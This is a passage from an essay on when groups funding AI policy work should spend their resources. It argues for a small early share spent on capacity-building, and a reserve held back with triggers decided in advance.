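| 67% | 84% | 50% |
| 90% | 98% | 92% |

The sharp thresholds become gradual shifts. If *q* is 50% and mistakes do harm, the all-or-nothing rule puts all effort into the later attempt. Using 31% of the effort now and saving the rest for later does 20% more expected good. If steerability has as flat a peak as in the urn model, a group loses little by acting several years early or late, so it need not spend much on finding the best date.

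A sensible plan for AI would use the early share mainly for work that will be useful whichever policy proves better. Governments need staff who can test models, researchers need better ways of measuring harm, and customers need alternatives to a few companies' products. These take years to build and make every later attempt to steer AI more effective. Temporary rules also belong in the early share, provided they do little damage if they are wrong. So do decisions about the few steps that nobody can take back, such as publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because anything learned after publication would come too late to prevent it.

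The rest should be held in reserve to respond to events. Political interest in AI rules has already faded and revived once, and a group that had spent everything in 2023 would have had nothing left for the revival. A reserve only helps if its holders will use it, so they might decide in advance what would make them spend it, such as a major bill reaching the House floor or evidence that AI can do most AI research without people.

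Several beliefs would change the proportions. Someone who expects AI to automate its own development within two years should use most of the reserve now, because there will be little time to learn and perhaps nothing left to influence. Someone who expects AI to spread through society over decades can hold more back. Someone who thinks today's proposals could easily make things worse should also hold back, but should put more into research, since waiting without learning achieves nothing. Anyone who thinks the default outcome is disastrous has more reason to fear inaction than a mistake.

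Other funders' plans also matter, because the returns depend on everyone's combined spending. Suppose a group has 20% of all the money available, the best overall division is 31% now and 69% later, and every other funder is saving for later. The group should then spend all its money now, even though it would save most of it if it were the only funder.
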